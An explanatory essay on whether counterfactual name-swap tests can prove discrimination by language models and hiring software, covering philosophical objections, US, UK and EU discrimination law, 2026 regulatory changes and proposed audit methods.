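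An anthropologist called Ursula visits a society that believes in witches and whose official test for a witch is whether the person weighs less than a duck. She shows people a woman who moves her mouth and waves a small stick, and she records whether they scream. In one version, the woman has warts and a pointed hat. If the hat and warts made viewers form only a belief about the woman's weight, the experiment would compare reactions to the same act. But if they make viewers see the stick as a wand, one group sees a witch casting a spell and the other sees a woman talking to herself, so the experiment compares reactions to different acts even though the movements are identical.

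Studies of prosecutors raise the same difficulty. They usually try to estimate

$$E[\,Y_i(D = b,\; X = x) - Y_i(D = w,\; X = x)\,]$$

where $D$ is the perceived race of a person under arrest (Black or white), $X$ is everything else in the file and $Y$ is whether the prosecutor brings charges. The notation implies that $X$ means the same thing in both terms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace it with

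$$E[\,Y_i(D = b\;\, DX = bx) - Y_i(D = w\;\, DX = wx)\,]$$

The term $DX$ stands for the file as a record of a person of that race. They leave out the comma between $D$ and $X$ because they don't think a prosecutor responds to the two as separate things. They compare this to reading the word "effect", which people don't read as an "e" and an "ffect" that interact.

Suppose a Black person and a white person are arrested, and neither has been arrested before. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest will find the clean record surprising for the Black person and ordinary for the white one. Matching the two on their records therefore makes them differ in how surprising those records are to the prosecutor. The same happens if both files say that the arrest took place in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn, since prosecutors may expect to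 find the Black person there but not the white one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite psychological research in which people more readily described a push as violent when the person pushing was Black.

A defender of these experiments can accept all of this. If a prosecutor interprets a clean record differently because of race, that is one way race affects the decision, and an experiment that changes the perceived race will include that effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument most weakens conclusions that discrimination is absent, and they don't claim that testing for discrimination is impossible.

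In a study that preceded their audit of hiring models, Gaebler, Goel and others found that prosecutors charged Black and white people with similar files at similar rates. They took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. But suppose police arrest Black people twice as often as white people for the same behaviour. Two earlier arrests on a Black person's record would then reflect the same conduct as one on a white person's. A prosecutor who treats equal records equally would be harsher on the Black person for the same conduct. For the same reason, a lower charging rate for Black people than for white people with equal records might reflect a correction for heavier policing rather than bias against white people.

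Researchers cannot use statistics to decide whether prosecutors should treat people alike when their records match or when their conduct matches. Researchers who hold the record fixed have taken a moral position, whether or not they state it. The difference they measure is real, but whether it counts as discrimination depends on that position.

### A word that describes and condemns

Kohler-Hausmann argues more broadly that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's phrase for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Unlike "bad", which expresses only a judgement, "chivalry" and "piety" also describe what kind of act someone performed, and applying them requires knowing a good deal about the society in question. Kohler-Hausmann defines discrimination as an action or practice that acts on or reproduces an aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable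 way.

To illustrate, she describes an island where the privileged class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks. When a Royal approaches, other islanders step off the pavement. A visiting anthropologist could hand out capes and sticks and show that people step aside for whoever has them. That result alone wouldn't show whether stepping aside was an act of submission or just a way of sharing a narrow pavement. The anthropologist would have to understand the island's hierarchy to interpret the act, and would also need a moral view of that hierarchy to condemn it.

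Weinberger replies that the cape experiment would still be worth doing because it would show whether islanders treat Royals differently on pavements, which someone might reasonably doubt. A person's claim of racial discrimination becomes much weaker if the same thing would have happened whatever their race. Mossé and colleagues similarly define direct discrimination as occurring only if race caused the worse treatment, so the causal effect is necessary but not sufficient.

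Weinberger also sees a drawback to giving up causal tests. Employers are usually allowed to reject a candidate they simply dislike. A law against racial discrimination has to distinguish those rejections from ones based on race, which is hard without some way of asking what difference race made.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's can provide evidence of discrimination. She argues that they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with equal credentials deserve an equal response. Similarly, the audit shows that Laura's name made "accept" more likely, but calling this discrimination adds the premise that a first name shouldn't influence advice about a job. That premise is easy to overlook because few people would dispute it.

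### When should the answers differ?

The table below makes that premise easier to see with other cases, separating whether the attribute changes the treatment from whether the treatment is wrong.

| Case | Does the attribute change the treatment? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests a lower salary to women | Yes | Yes, on most views |
| A chatbot suggests different cancer screening to women and men | Yes | No, if the advice suits the user's body |
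| A parent forbids a child, but not an adult, to watch a violent series | Yes | No |
| An employer dismisses everyone who needs lighter duties, including a pregnant worker | No, compared with a man who has the same need | Yes, if fairness requires allowing for pregnancy |
| A chatbot tells every user that women make poor managers | No | Yes |

If a 55-year-old asks a chatbot which cancer screening to discuss with a doctor, good advice may include prostate screening for a man and cervical screening for a woman. An audit that required identical answers would penalise accurate advice. Kasirzadeh and Smart acknowledge that using race or gender is often considered acceptable in medicine, and cite prostate cancer screening as an example, though they say they are reporting this practice, not promoting it.

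The justification here depends on anatomy, and sex is a convenient but imperfect proxy for it. A transgender man called Thomas may need cervical screening, and a woman who has had a hysterectomy may not. A stored first name is an even less reliable proxy. A model can therefore be right to change its answer when the user states the relevant facts, but wrong to change it because of a name alone. Demir and colleagues exempt requests to which demographic information is relevant, and applying that exemption requires this kind of judgement. Race is harder because a difference in average risk may reflect ancestry, living conditions or access to care, and the best advice may depend on which of these is responsible.

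Equal treatment can also be unfair. Kohler-Hausmann imagines an employer who says it dismissed a woman because she needed physical accommodations, not because she was pregnant. If the employer would also have dismissed a man with the same needs, a comparison that holds those needs fixed shows no difference. But such needs are part of pregnancy, so holding them fixed removes what is in dispute. Whether the dismissal was discriminatory depends on what an employer owes a pregnant worker.

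Advice on negotiation can create a similar problem. Suppose employers in Laura's field penalise women, but not men, for making firm demands. If the chatbot tells both Laura and Thomas to make a firm demand, an audit will find no difference between the answers, but Laura will be worse off for following the advice. If it gives only Laura a gentler script, it may protect her from the penalty but also steer her towards lower pay. Giving enough women the gentler script would also help preserve the expectation that women shouldn't make firm demands, which is why the script was useful in the first place. Kohler-Hausmann's definition covers practices that reproduce a category, so the advice could count as discriminatory under it even if it helped Laura. A better answer might explain the risk to women and leave the decision to the user, and the chatbot could give that answer to everyone.

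Mossé and colleagues separate two causal questions that are easy to confuse in such cases. They consider a girl called Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether they would have let her watch it if she had been an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. For Laura, the questions are what the chatbot would have advised if she had been a man, and what it would have advised if employers didn't treat men and women differently. Rerunning the prompt with a different name can provide evidence about the first question, but no rerun can answer the second, because the model learned from text that people wrote under the existing norms.

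### Which objections apply to a language model?

Most of this debate concerns human decision-makers, who respond to faces, voices and gestures. Laura's chatbot received only text, and the auditor measures how much the probability of "accept" changes when one word of that text is different.

Holland's objection doesn't apply to this difference, because the unit is the model together with the rest of its input, and that stays the same when the name changes. Modularity isn't a problem either, because an auditor can change any word of the input without changing the others. The model may interpret the rest of the message differently under the two names, as the prosecutor did with the clean record. The difference is still definite, because the measurement includes whatever the model does with the combination, so the auditor can establish that the name changed the odds without a theory of gender.

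Weinberger's problem of open-ended signals is also less severe, because the auditor can see every word that reached the model. But the auditor still has to decide which words signal sex, and in a long memory full of hobbies, friends and old work problems, there may be no clear answer.

The objections apply again when the auditor attributes the difference to sex, because a name also carries associations with age and social class. An auditor who considers class separate from gender will compare a woman's name with a man's name from the same class. One who agrees with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann may argue that some of these associations are part of what gender means, so matching names on them removes part of the effect. Testing several cues shows whether the effect is stable, but it can't establish which associations belong to gender.

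The constitution objection applies fully to any claim about what Laura would have read if she had been a man, because rerunning the software can't show how her life would have been different. Auditors can avoid much of the philosophical difficulty by making only the narrower claim about the name, as long as nobody later presents it as the broader one.

The thick-concept objection applies to a language model just as it does to a person. Two auditors could agree that the name moved the probability by 10 points, and that other women's names moved it just as far, but still disagree about whether the advice discriminated against Laura, and more reruns would not settle the disagreement. One might think that a chatbot should never advise women more cautiously than men, while the other might think this is acceptable when employers do penalise women who negotiate.

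## What does discrimination law require someone to prove?

A court has to resolve that disagreement by applying a statute. Statutes in the US, the EU and the UK divide discrimination into two kinds, which require different evidence.

| | Worse treatment because of a protected attribute | Neutral practice that disadvantages a group |
|---|---|---|
| **US term** | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
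| **EU and UK term** | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination |
| **Typical evidence** | How the same decision-maker treated, or would have treated, someone of another race or sex | Outcomes for whole groups |
| **Possible defence** | Very limited | The practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose |

Individual counterfactuals are relevant to direct discrimination. The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines this as treating a person less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than one treats "or would treat" others, so a claimant can rely on an imaginary comparator. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a husband and wife, both 61, went to a council pool, where he paid 75p to swim and she got in free. The council gave free entry to anyone of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council did not intend to disadvantage men, but the House of Lords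 ruled in Mr James's favour because he would have swum free if he had been a woman.

The US Supreme Court took a similar view of accurate generalisations in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court ruled this unlawful because the statute protects individuals, and many women don't live longer than the average man. An employer whose model lowers women's scores could not defend the model just by showing that its predictions are right on average.

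American law is less clear about who, if anyone, intended what a model does. Disparate treatment usually requires intent. An employer who writes a rule lowering women's scores is liable even without hostility to women, but courts have not settled whether the same applies to an employer who buys a model that learned the rule from its training text. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant's disparate-impact claim against a maker of screening software proceed in *Mobley v. Workday*, but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

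### Neutral practices and group statistics

Disparate impact began with a power company in North Carolina that required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. Neither requirement had anything to do with the work, and both excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, explains the three steps that later cases laid down:

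1. The claimant shows a statistically significant disparity, typically one with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The comparison is with people who were qualified and available for the job, not with the population at large.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer equally well.

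Rerunning one application under another name doesn't help with the first step. It misses penalties for traits such as career breaks, because those penalties show up only when women's and men's results are compared. And if the name itself lowers the score, the practice isn't neutral, and the claim is for disparate treatment.

Individuals still matter in these cases, though. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black state employees passed a written promotion test at about two-thirds the rate of white employees. The state then chose among those who passed, promoting 22.9% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this "bottom line" was no defence against claims by the Black employees who had failed the test.

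UK law requires claimants to prove that a practice disadvantaged both their group and them personally. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a civil service test that minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the claimants didn't need to explain the gap, which would help anyone challenging an opaque model. EU directives also permit evidence other than statistics, since they define indirect discrimination to include a practice that "would put" a group at a particular disadvantage.

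### But-for causation

In disparate-treatment cases, the claimant must link the harm to a protected attribute. The usual legal test is but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without that attribute.

Someone who sues over a refused contract under Section 1981, an 1866 law that guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens, must allege at the outset, and eventually prove, that they would have got the contract but for their race. The Supreme Court established this in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). The cable company Comcast had declined to carry channels owned by the Black entrepreneur Byron Allen, citing low demand and limited capacity, and Allen's company sued. An appeals court had ruled that the case could proceed if race played some part in the refusal, but the Supreme Court rejected that standard.

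Three months later the Court applied the same test to Title VII in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which concerned workers dismissed for being gay or transgender. According to the majority opinion, the test means to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes. If a crash would not have happened unless one driver had run a red light and the other had failed to signal, both mistakes caused it. An employer therefore can't escape liability just by pointing to a second reason. (The justices' quarrel over the right comparator for a gay man concerned which one thing to change.)

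*Bostock*'s instruction resembles an audit, but it assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outcome. If Title VII covered Laura's chatbot, she would have to show in a civil case that the name more likely than not made the difference. Reruns alone place that probability between 1/6 and 5/6, so they can't establish whether it exceeds one half. If the service used Gumbel-max sampling and nobody kept the generator state, the probability is 1/6 and she would lose.

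If 1,000 women called Laura sent the same message, about 600 would read "accept", compared with about 500 if the name on file had been "Thomas". The name must have changed the answer for at least 100 or so of them, however the randomness in the two cases is coupled. Under shared noise, each of the 600 has only a one in six chance of being among those 100. None of them can therefore win her case, although the service has certainly harmed some of them.

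A plaintiff could avoid the need for a coupling by defining the harm as worse odds of a good answer rather than as a worse answer. *Comcast* left open the related question of whether Section 1981 protects only the final contract or also an equal chance during negotiations. Justice Ginsburg argued in a separate opinion that it protects both.

### Motivating factors and Bavli's alternative

Title VII offers claimants an easier test. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), six justices agreed that once an employee had shown that sex was a motivating factor in a decision, the employer had to prove that it would have decided the same way regardless. Congress changed this rule in 1991, so an employer now breaks the law if a protected attribute was a motivating factor. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but the claimant can't get damages or reinstatement,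 only remedies such as a court order and legal fees. Claimants alleging age discrimination or retaliation must still prove but-for causation.

In *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law*, the law professor Hillel Bavli (2020) argues that both tests are defective. He imagines an employer who sets out to promote a man and passes over Lisa, who was also much less qualified than the man promoted. Lisa fails the but-for test because she would have lost the promotion anyway, so an employer who deliberately discriminated escapes liability. The motivating-factor test holds the employer liable but, in Bavli's view, only by abandoning causation. The test is vague, and it lets a jury rely on intuition about whether discrimination "motivated" a decision that it may not have affected.

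Bavli proposes replacing both with the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from tort law. Under this test, a factor is a cause if some set of conditions that actually existed was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that factor.

Suppose a scoring model starts each candidate at 100 and rejects anyone below 70. It takes 28 points off Lisa for never having managed anyone, 27 for being new to the field, and 5 for having a woman's name, which leaves her with 40. A man with the same record would score 45 and also be rejected, so the name fails the but-for test. But if the model had deducted points only for her lack of management experience, she would have passed with 72. Adding the deduction for her name brings her down to 67. Those two deductions are enough to reject her, and the name is necessary for that, so it passes the NESS test.

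Language models have no such list of deductions. An auditor could approximate the test by adding management experience to Lisa's résumé and then swapping the name again. The result would show that the name can change the outcome in a closer case. That is useful, but the test is liberal, because Lisa still wouldn't get the job if the model were corrected. Bavli would use the rules on damages to prevent claimants in her position from receiving a windfall.

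### Who has to prove it?

In most US cases, the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant. The employer has to offer a lawful reason for its decision, but the claimant then has to show that discrimination was the real reason.

Under EU equality law, once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden shifts to the other side to prove that there was none. The rule grew out of cases about secretive employers. In *Danfoss* (1989), workers in Denmark couldn't tell how their employer calculated individual pay supplements. The European Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, an employer with such an opaque system had to prove that it didn't discriminate.

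A claimant still has to find the facts that suggest discrimination. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, twice applied for a job at a German software company and never got an interview. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU law gave her no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. It added that a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose any information as a factor against it. UK tribunals apply a similar two-stage rule, and the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) that the claimant must prove the facts for the first stage.

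The burden of proof could decide a case based on an individual audit. Suppose Laura's auditor shows through several hundred reruns that her name raised the probability of "accept" by 10 points. The probability that her name changed the original response could still be anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6. If a European court accepted the reruns as grounds for a presumption of discrimination, the company would bear that uncertainty. The company is also the only party that could have stored the generator state. In a US court, Laura would bear the uncertainty.

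### What testers have been able to prove

Courts have experience with staged comparisons. In the late 1970s, a fair housing group near Richmond, Virginia, sent testers who did not want to rent to ask about apartments owned by Havens Realty. The company told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had nothing available, but told Kent Willis, who was white, that it had vacancies.

In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that Coleman could sue even though she was a tester who didn't intend to rent. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it isn't, so the lie itself injured her. Willis was told the truth and so had no such claim as a tester. The ruling settled who may sue but left open how much a test proves. Lower courts have since used paired tests as evidence of how landlords treat people. Testers' right to sue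 is less secure in employment cases. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed testers to sue under Title VII but not under Section 1981, because they had never wanted a contract.

The Court also let the housing group sue for the resources it had spent fighting Havens's practices. But in a 2024 case about an abortion drug, the Supreme Court called *Havens* unusual and declined to extend it to organisations that spend money opposing a policy. A nonprofit therefore can't assume that paying for an audit gives it a right to sue.

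In Europe such comparisons are called situation testing. In 2002 France's highest court accepted evidence from anti-racism campaigners' tests of nightclubs. Since 2006 the French penal code has provided that refusing someone a service for a discriminatory reason is an offence even if that person requested the service only to expose discrimination, as long as the discrimination is proven. In 2008 the Swedish Supreme Court upheld damages for people a bar had turned away during a test. In a civil case, a test may only need to create a presumption of discrimination, which shifts the burden of proof to the defendant.

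A chatbot is easier to test than a letting agent, but each comparison proves less. If a letting agent tells one person that a flat is vacant and another that it is taken on the same afternoon, the difference needs an explanation. A chatbot's answers to two people may differ only because of random sampling.

### The rules in December 2026

In the US, federal agencies have spent the past year and a half withdrawing from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop using it wherever the law allows. The main changes since then are these:

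- **Federal funding.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, which cover recipients of federal money, in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on 11 June.
- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). As Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the rule on 29 October.
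- **Housing.** HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. A later HUD document still describes this as a proposal.
- **Jobs.** In June the Justice Department declared the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. The EEOC has since sent a plan to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

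None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion leaves private claims and state-law claims intact. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. Title VI is the exception, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under its disparate-impact regulations. When an agency deletes those regulations, nobody else can take over enforcement.

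The retreat makes individual counterfactuals more important in the US because disparate treatment is the only theory federal agencies still accept, but intent is no easier to prove.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is entirely about group statistics. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year, and they have to publish a summary. For each sex, race and combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

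$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 180 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men, the ratio for women is 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. The law sets no minimum ratio, but the EEOC's guidelines generally treat one below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool would pass. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.25). With 10,000 of each and the same rates, chance would not be a plausible explanation, but the ratio would still be 0.9. Because the ratio compares averages, it also doesn't show opposite effects that cancel out.

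Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of care and annual impact assessments on companies, but the state repealed it before it took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not require group statistics. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, lending, housing, insurance and health care. If an automated tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company that used it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. The person can then ask for the tool's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used, correct wrong data, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

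Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, though people keep their existing right to sue for discrimination. The details are not yet certain, because the rules are still a draft, dated 6 October, and the attorney general must adopt final ones by 1 January. Crenshaw, a business lobbyist, objects to the draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

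California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's ban on job discrimination covers automated tools. They don't require employers to test for bias, but whether an employer tested, how well, and what it did about the results can all count as evidence. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the state's separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. These rules let people request information about how a system reached a decision about them.

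The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act itself gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in an individual decision.

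| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Group statistics | Individual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII disparate impact | In force, but federal agencies are withdrawing | Needed to prove a claim | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yes, impact ratios | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, after an adverse outcome |
| California employment rules | In force | Not required, but useful as evidence | No |
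| California privacy rules | Start 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, on request |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Bias checks, but no set statistic | Yes |

None of the explanations in the last column has to include a counterfactual about a protected attribute. A company could truthfully tell Lisa that the model marked her down for inexperience, even if it would have accepted an equally inexperienced man. Someone has to run the comparison to discover that. Whether outsiders should have a right to run it is a separate debate.

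### When does chatbot advice fall under these laws?

Most of these laws regulate particular relationships, such as those between employer and worker or lender and borrower. Bains acknowledges that US civil rights statutes leave gaps in important sectors. Laura's chatbot falls into one of these gaps, because the company that runs it isn't her employer and only gives her advice on a decision she makes herself.

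Whether a chatbot's response is unlawful can depend on who provides the chatbot. A landlord's chatbot that tells Lakisha nothing is available but offers Emily a viewing does what the agent did in *Havens*. A bank's chatbot that talks women out of applying for a loan may also break the law, since US credit rules forbid lenders to discourage applicants because of sex or race. However, Bloomberg Government reports that the new federal rule makes such claims harder to bring. An employer that gives its staff a career assistant could be liable under Title VII if the assistant's advice affected their pay or promotion.

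For a general-purpose chatbot, what someone must prove depends on the country and the protected attribute. The US federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels, restaurants and cinemas, and doesn't mention sex. Section 1981 might help a Black subscriber who gets worse service under the same contract, but it doesn't cover sex either. California's Unruh Act covers sex and applies to businesses of every kind, but claimants generally have to prove intent.

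European law is broader. The UK's Equality Act covers services to the public whether or not the user pays, and treats lower-quality service as a form of refusal. On its face, that would include giving women worse advice. But the Act exempts "content services", a term from broadcasting and telecommunications law, and a chatbot company might argue that it provides one. The EU's directive on sex equality in goods and services also exempts media content.

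Colorado's new law on automated decision-making excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in natural language, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends it for decisions about people in the covered areas and its terms of use prohibit such uses. A general chatbot can meet both conditions with a paragraph in its terms. Colorado's other new law, on chatbot safety, applies to services like Laura's. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists requirements that include estimating users' ages, disclosing that the user is talking to an AI and responding to signs of self-harm, but it lists no requirement to give women and men the same advice.

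## What audit evidence could a regulator accept?

A chatbot that only gives advice may fall outside these laws, but an employer that uses the same model to screen applicants does not. A regulator investigating either one needs to know exactly what an audit has established. People who call a model biased may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
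|---|---|
| The model reacts to a cue in this prompt | Enough reruns of the exact input under each version of the cue to rule out chance |
| This response would probably have been different | Proof that the model reacts to the cue, plus either knowledge of the sampler's noise or bounds that lie entirely above one half |
| This user suffered discrimination | Worse treatment, several cues that point to the protected attribute and not to one name, and a law that forbids the treatment |
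| The system disadvantages a group | Outcomes by group, for people who are typical of those the system serves |

Laura's reruns can show that her name affects the model's answers, but not that the answer she received would probably have been different with another name. They also don't prove anything about how the company treats women in general. The company can't answer her complaint with a good impact ratio, because that ratio compares outcomes between groups and her complaint is about a single answer.

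### An audit of single hiring decisions

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, by the independent researcher Jay Barach, describes an audit for software that scores job applicants. The auditor divides the facts about a candidate into qualifications and stand-ins for protected attributes. The auditor then sets the stand-ins to the values of an advantaged group and has the software score the candidate again. If $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x_0)$ the new one, the score shift is

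$$\Delta = s(x) - s(x_0)$$

A negative shift means the stand-ins lowered the score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, the auditor flags the decision.

Without access to commercial hiring software, Barach trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as passing the screen. In a test on 14,653 records, 8.0% of decisions flipped. Only 0.9% were "harmed candidates", Barach's term for people the model rejected but would have passed with the advantaged values.

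Barach then ranked the decisions by the size of the shift. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.963 at separating flipped decisions from the rest, while ranking by membership of a disadvantaged group scored 0.672. A reviewer who read only the 5% of files with the largest shifts would find 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% if the files were ranked by group.

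These figures don't show how well the audit finds discrimination. The evaluation counts a decision as biased if it flips when the stand-ins change, and the same two scores determine both the flip and the shift. The 0.963 therefore measures only how well the size of a score change predicts whether the score crossed the pass mark. Anyone with both scores can see every flip directly, so a reviewer could open only the files of the 130 or so harmed candidates instead of reading about 730 files to find 73 of them.

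The choice of advantaged values also affects the result. In 7.1% of decisions, switching to these values turned a pass into a fail, so more than half of the candidates who passed would have failed with values that were supposed to help them. In a logistic regression like this one, switching every attribute to its most favoured value can't lower anyone's score. The model must therefore have favoured the supposedly disadvantaged value of at least one attribute, most likely age. Barach counts people over 40 as disadvantaged, as US age-discrimination law does, but in census data they tend to earn more than younger people.

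Barach's method also produces a written explanation, which is weaker evidence than the scores. One rejected candidate scored 28.1, but scored 66.3 with the advantaged values. In the explanation, sex accounts for 9.8 points of the difference, age for 7.2 and race for 4.5, which together make up only slightly more than half of it. The explanation comes from a simpler model fitted to the scores, so a regulator should rely on the scores.

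A language model is harder to audit than a logistic regression on census records. Census records have a separate column for each attribute, and the regression returns the same score every time, so two queries are enough to check whether a decision flips. With a language model, nobody can list every word in Laura's message that might stand in for her sex. If the model also samples its answers, two queries provide almost no evidence of whether her sex affects the response.

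Even on census data, the audit could detect only the influence of the stand-ins on its list. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's pass rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's. That was still far below the four-fifths benchmark, because education and working hours also differed between the sexes. Barach calls a large shift "a signal, not a verdict". That seems right, and such a shift is a good reason for someone to look at the file.

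### A right to rerun the decision

Most rejected applicants can't run such a test because they have no access to the software. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compared the outcomes of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions with the evidence the complainants had obtained. Among resolved cases, complainants with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), counting settlements of $50,000 or more as successes. Those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the company's explanation made no visible difference, and the four complainants who had received detailed explanations but no other evidence all lost.

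The 93% doesn't predict how the next complainant would fare with better access. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, and complainants who get the evidence and find nothing may drop their claims. Companies may settle once damaging documents come out, whatever the merits. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong, so the strength of the case may explain both the access and the win.

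The coding adds to the doubt because Stewart did all of it alone and, in borderline cases, recorded partial access if complainants could state a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier with a good case. Stewart also lists *Twitter v. Taamneh* as a case with full access that failed because of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. But the Supreme Court decided that case on the complaint alone, before any evidence was gathered, and didn't rely on Section 230. It is still plausible that access matters a great deal, but these cases can't show how much.

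Stewart proposes letting people test a decision without suing. After an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part, the person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of the application. The company would return a score for each, without revealing how the model works. If a change reversed the outcome or moved the person by more than 15 percentile points, the person would have grounds for an appeal, where the company would have to justify the difference.

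In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and changing "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" raises it to 0.58. Both results need careful interpretation because the new name changes her apparent sex and ethnicity at once, and a 2011 graduate who still claims 25 years of experience is an unusual candidate.

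A reversed outcome is far too easy to obtain from a model that samples its answers. Suppose names have no effect, and Laura tries ten other names once each. The chance of at least one "negotiate" answer is $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or over 99%. If she instead used all 50 queries to properly compare two names, with 25 runs each, she would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

Stewart limits the number of queries to stop people from working out the system's decision rule. Running the same two texts hundreds of times reveals little about that rule, so limiting the number of different texts instead of the number of runs would protect the company almost as well and still allow a proper test. Laura would probably not qualify, because the chatbot gave her advice but didn't make a decision.

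### Are a model's outputs reproducible?

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, are more confident in the law as it stands. They argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was written for. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everybody and, unlike a hiring manager, can be rerun with altered applications. They describe algorithmic outputs as "deterministic and reproducible".

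Taken literally, this is wrong for a chatbot that samples its answers, as Kim and Eisler partly concede. They write that a language model's individual outputs vary but come from a fixed distribution, so patterns across a population stay stable. That is a good answer for claims about groups. If a model advises 10,000 women and 10,000 men once each, and recommends accepting with probability 0.6 for women and 0.5 for men, the observed gap will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. This doesn't help Laura, whose complaint is about a single response.

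Kim and Eisler think disparate-impact claims against algorithms are rare because victims lack information, not because the law is inadequate. They propose letting testers sue over algorithmic systems, requiring employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to see aggregate results. The reports and aggregate results would supply much of the evidence for claims about groups, but very little for a complaint about one response.

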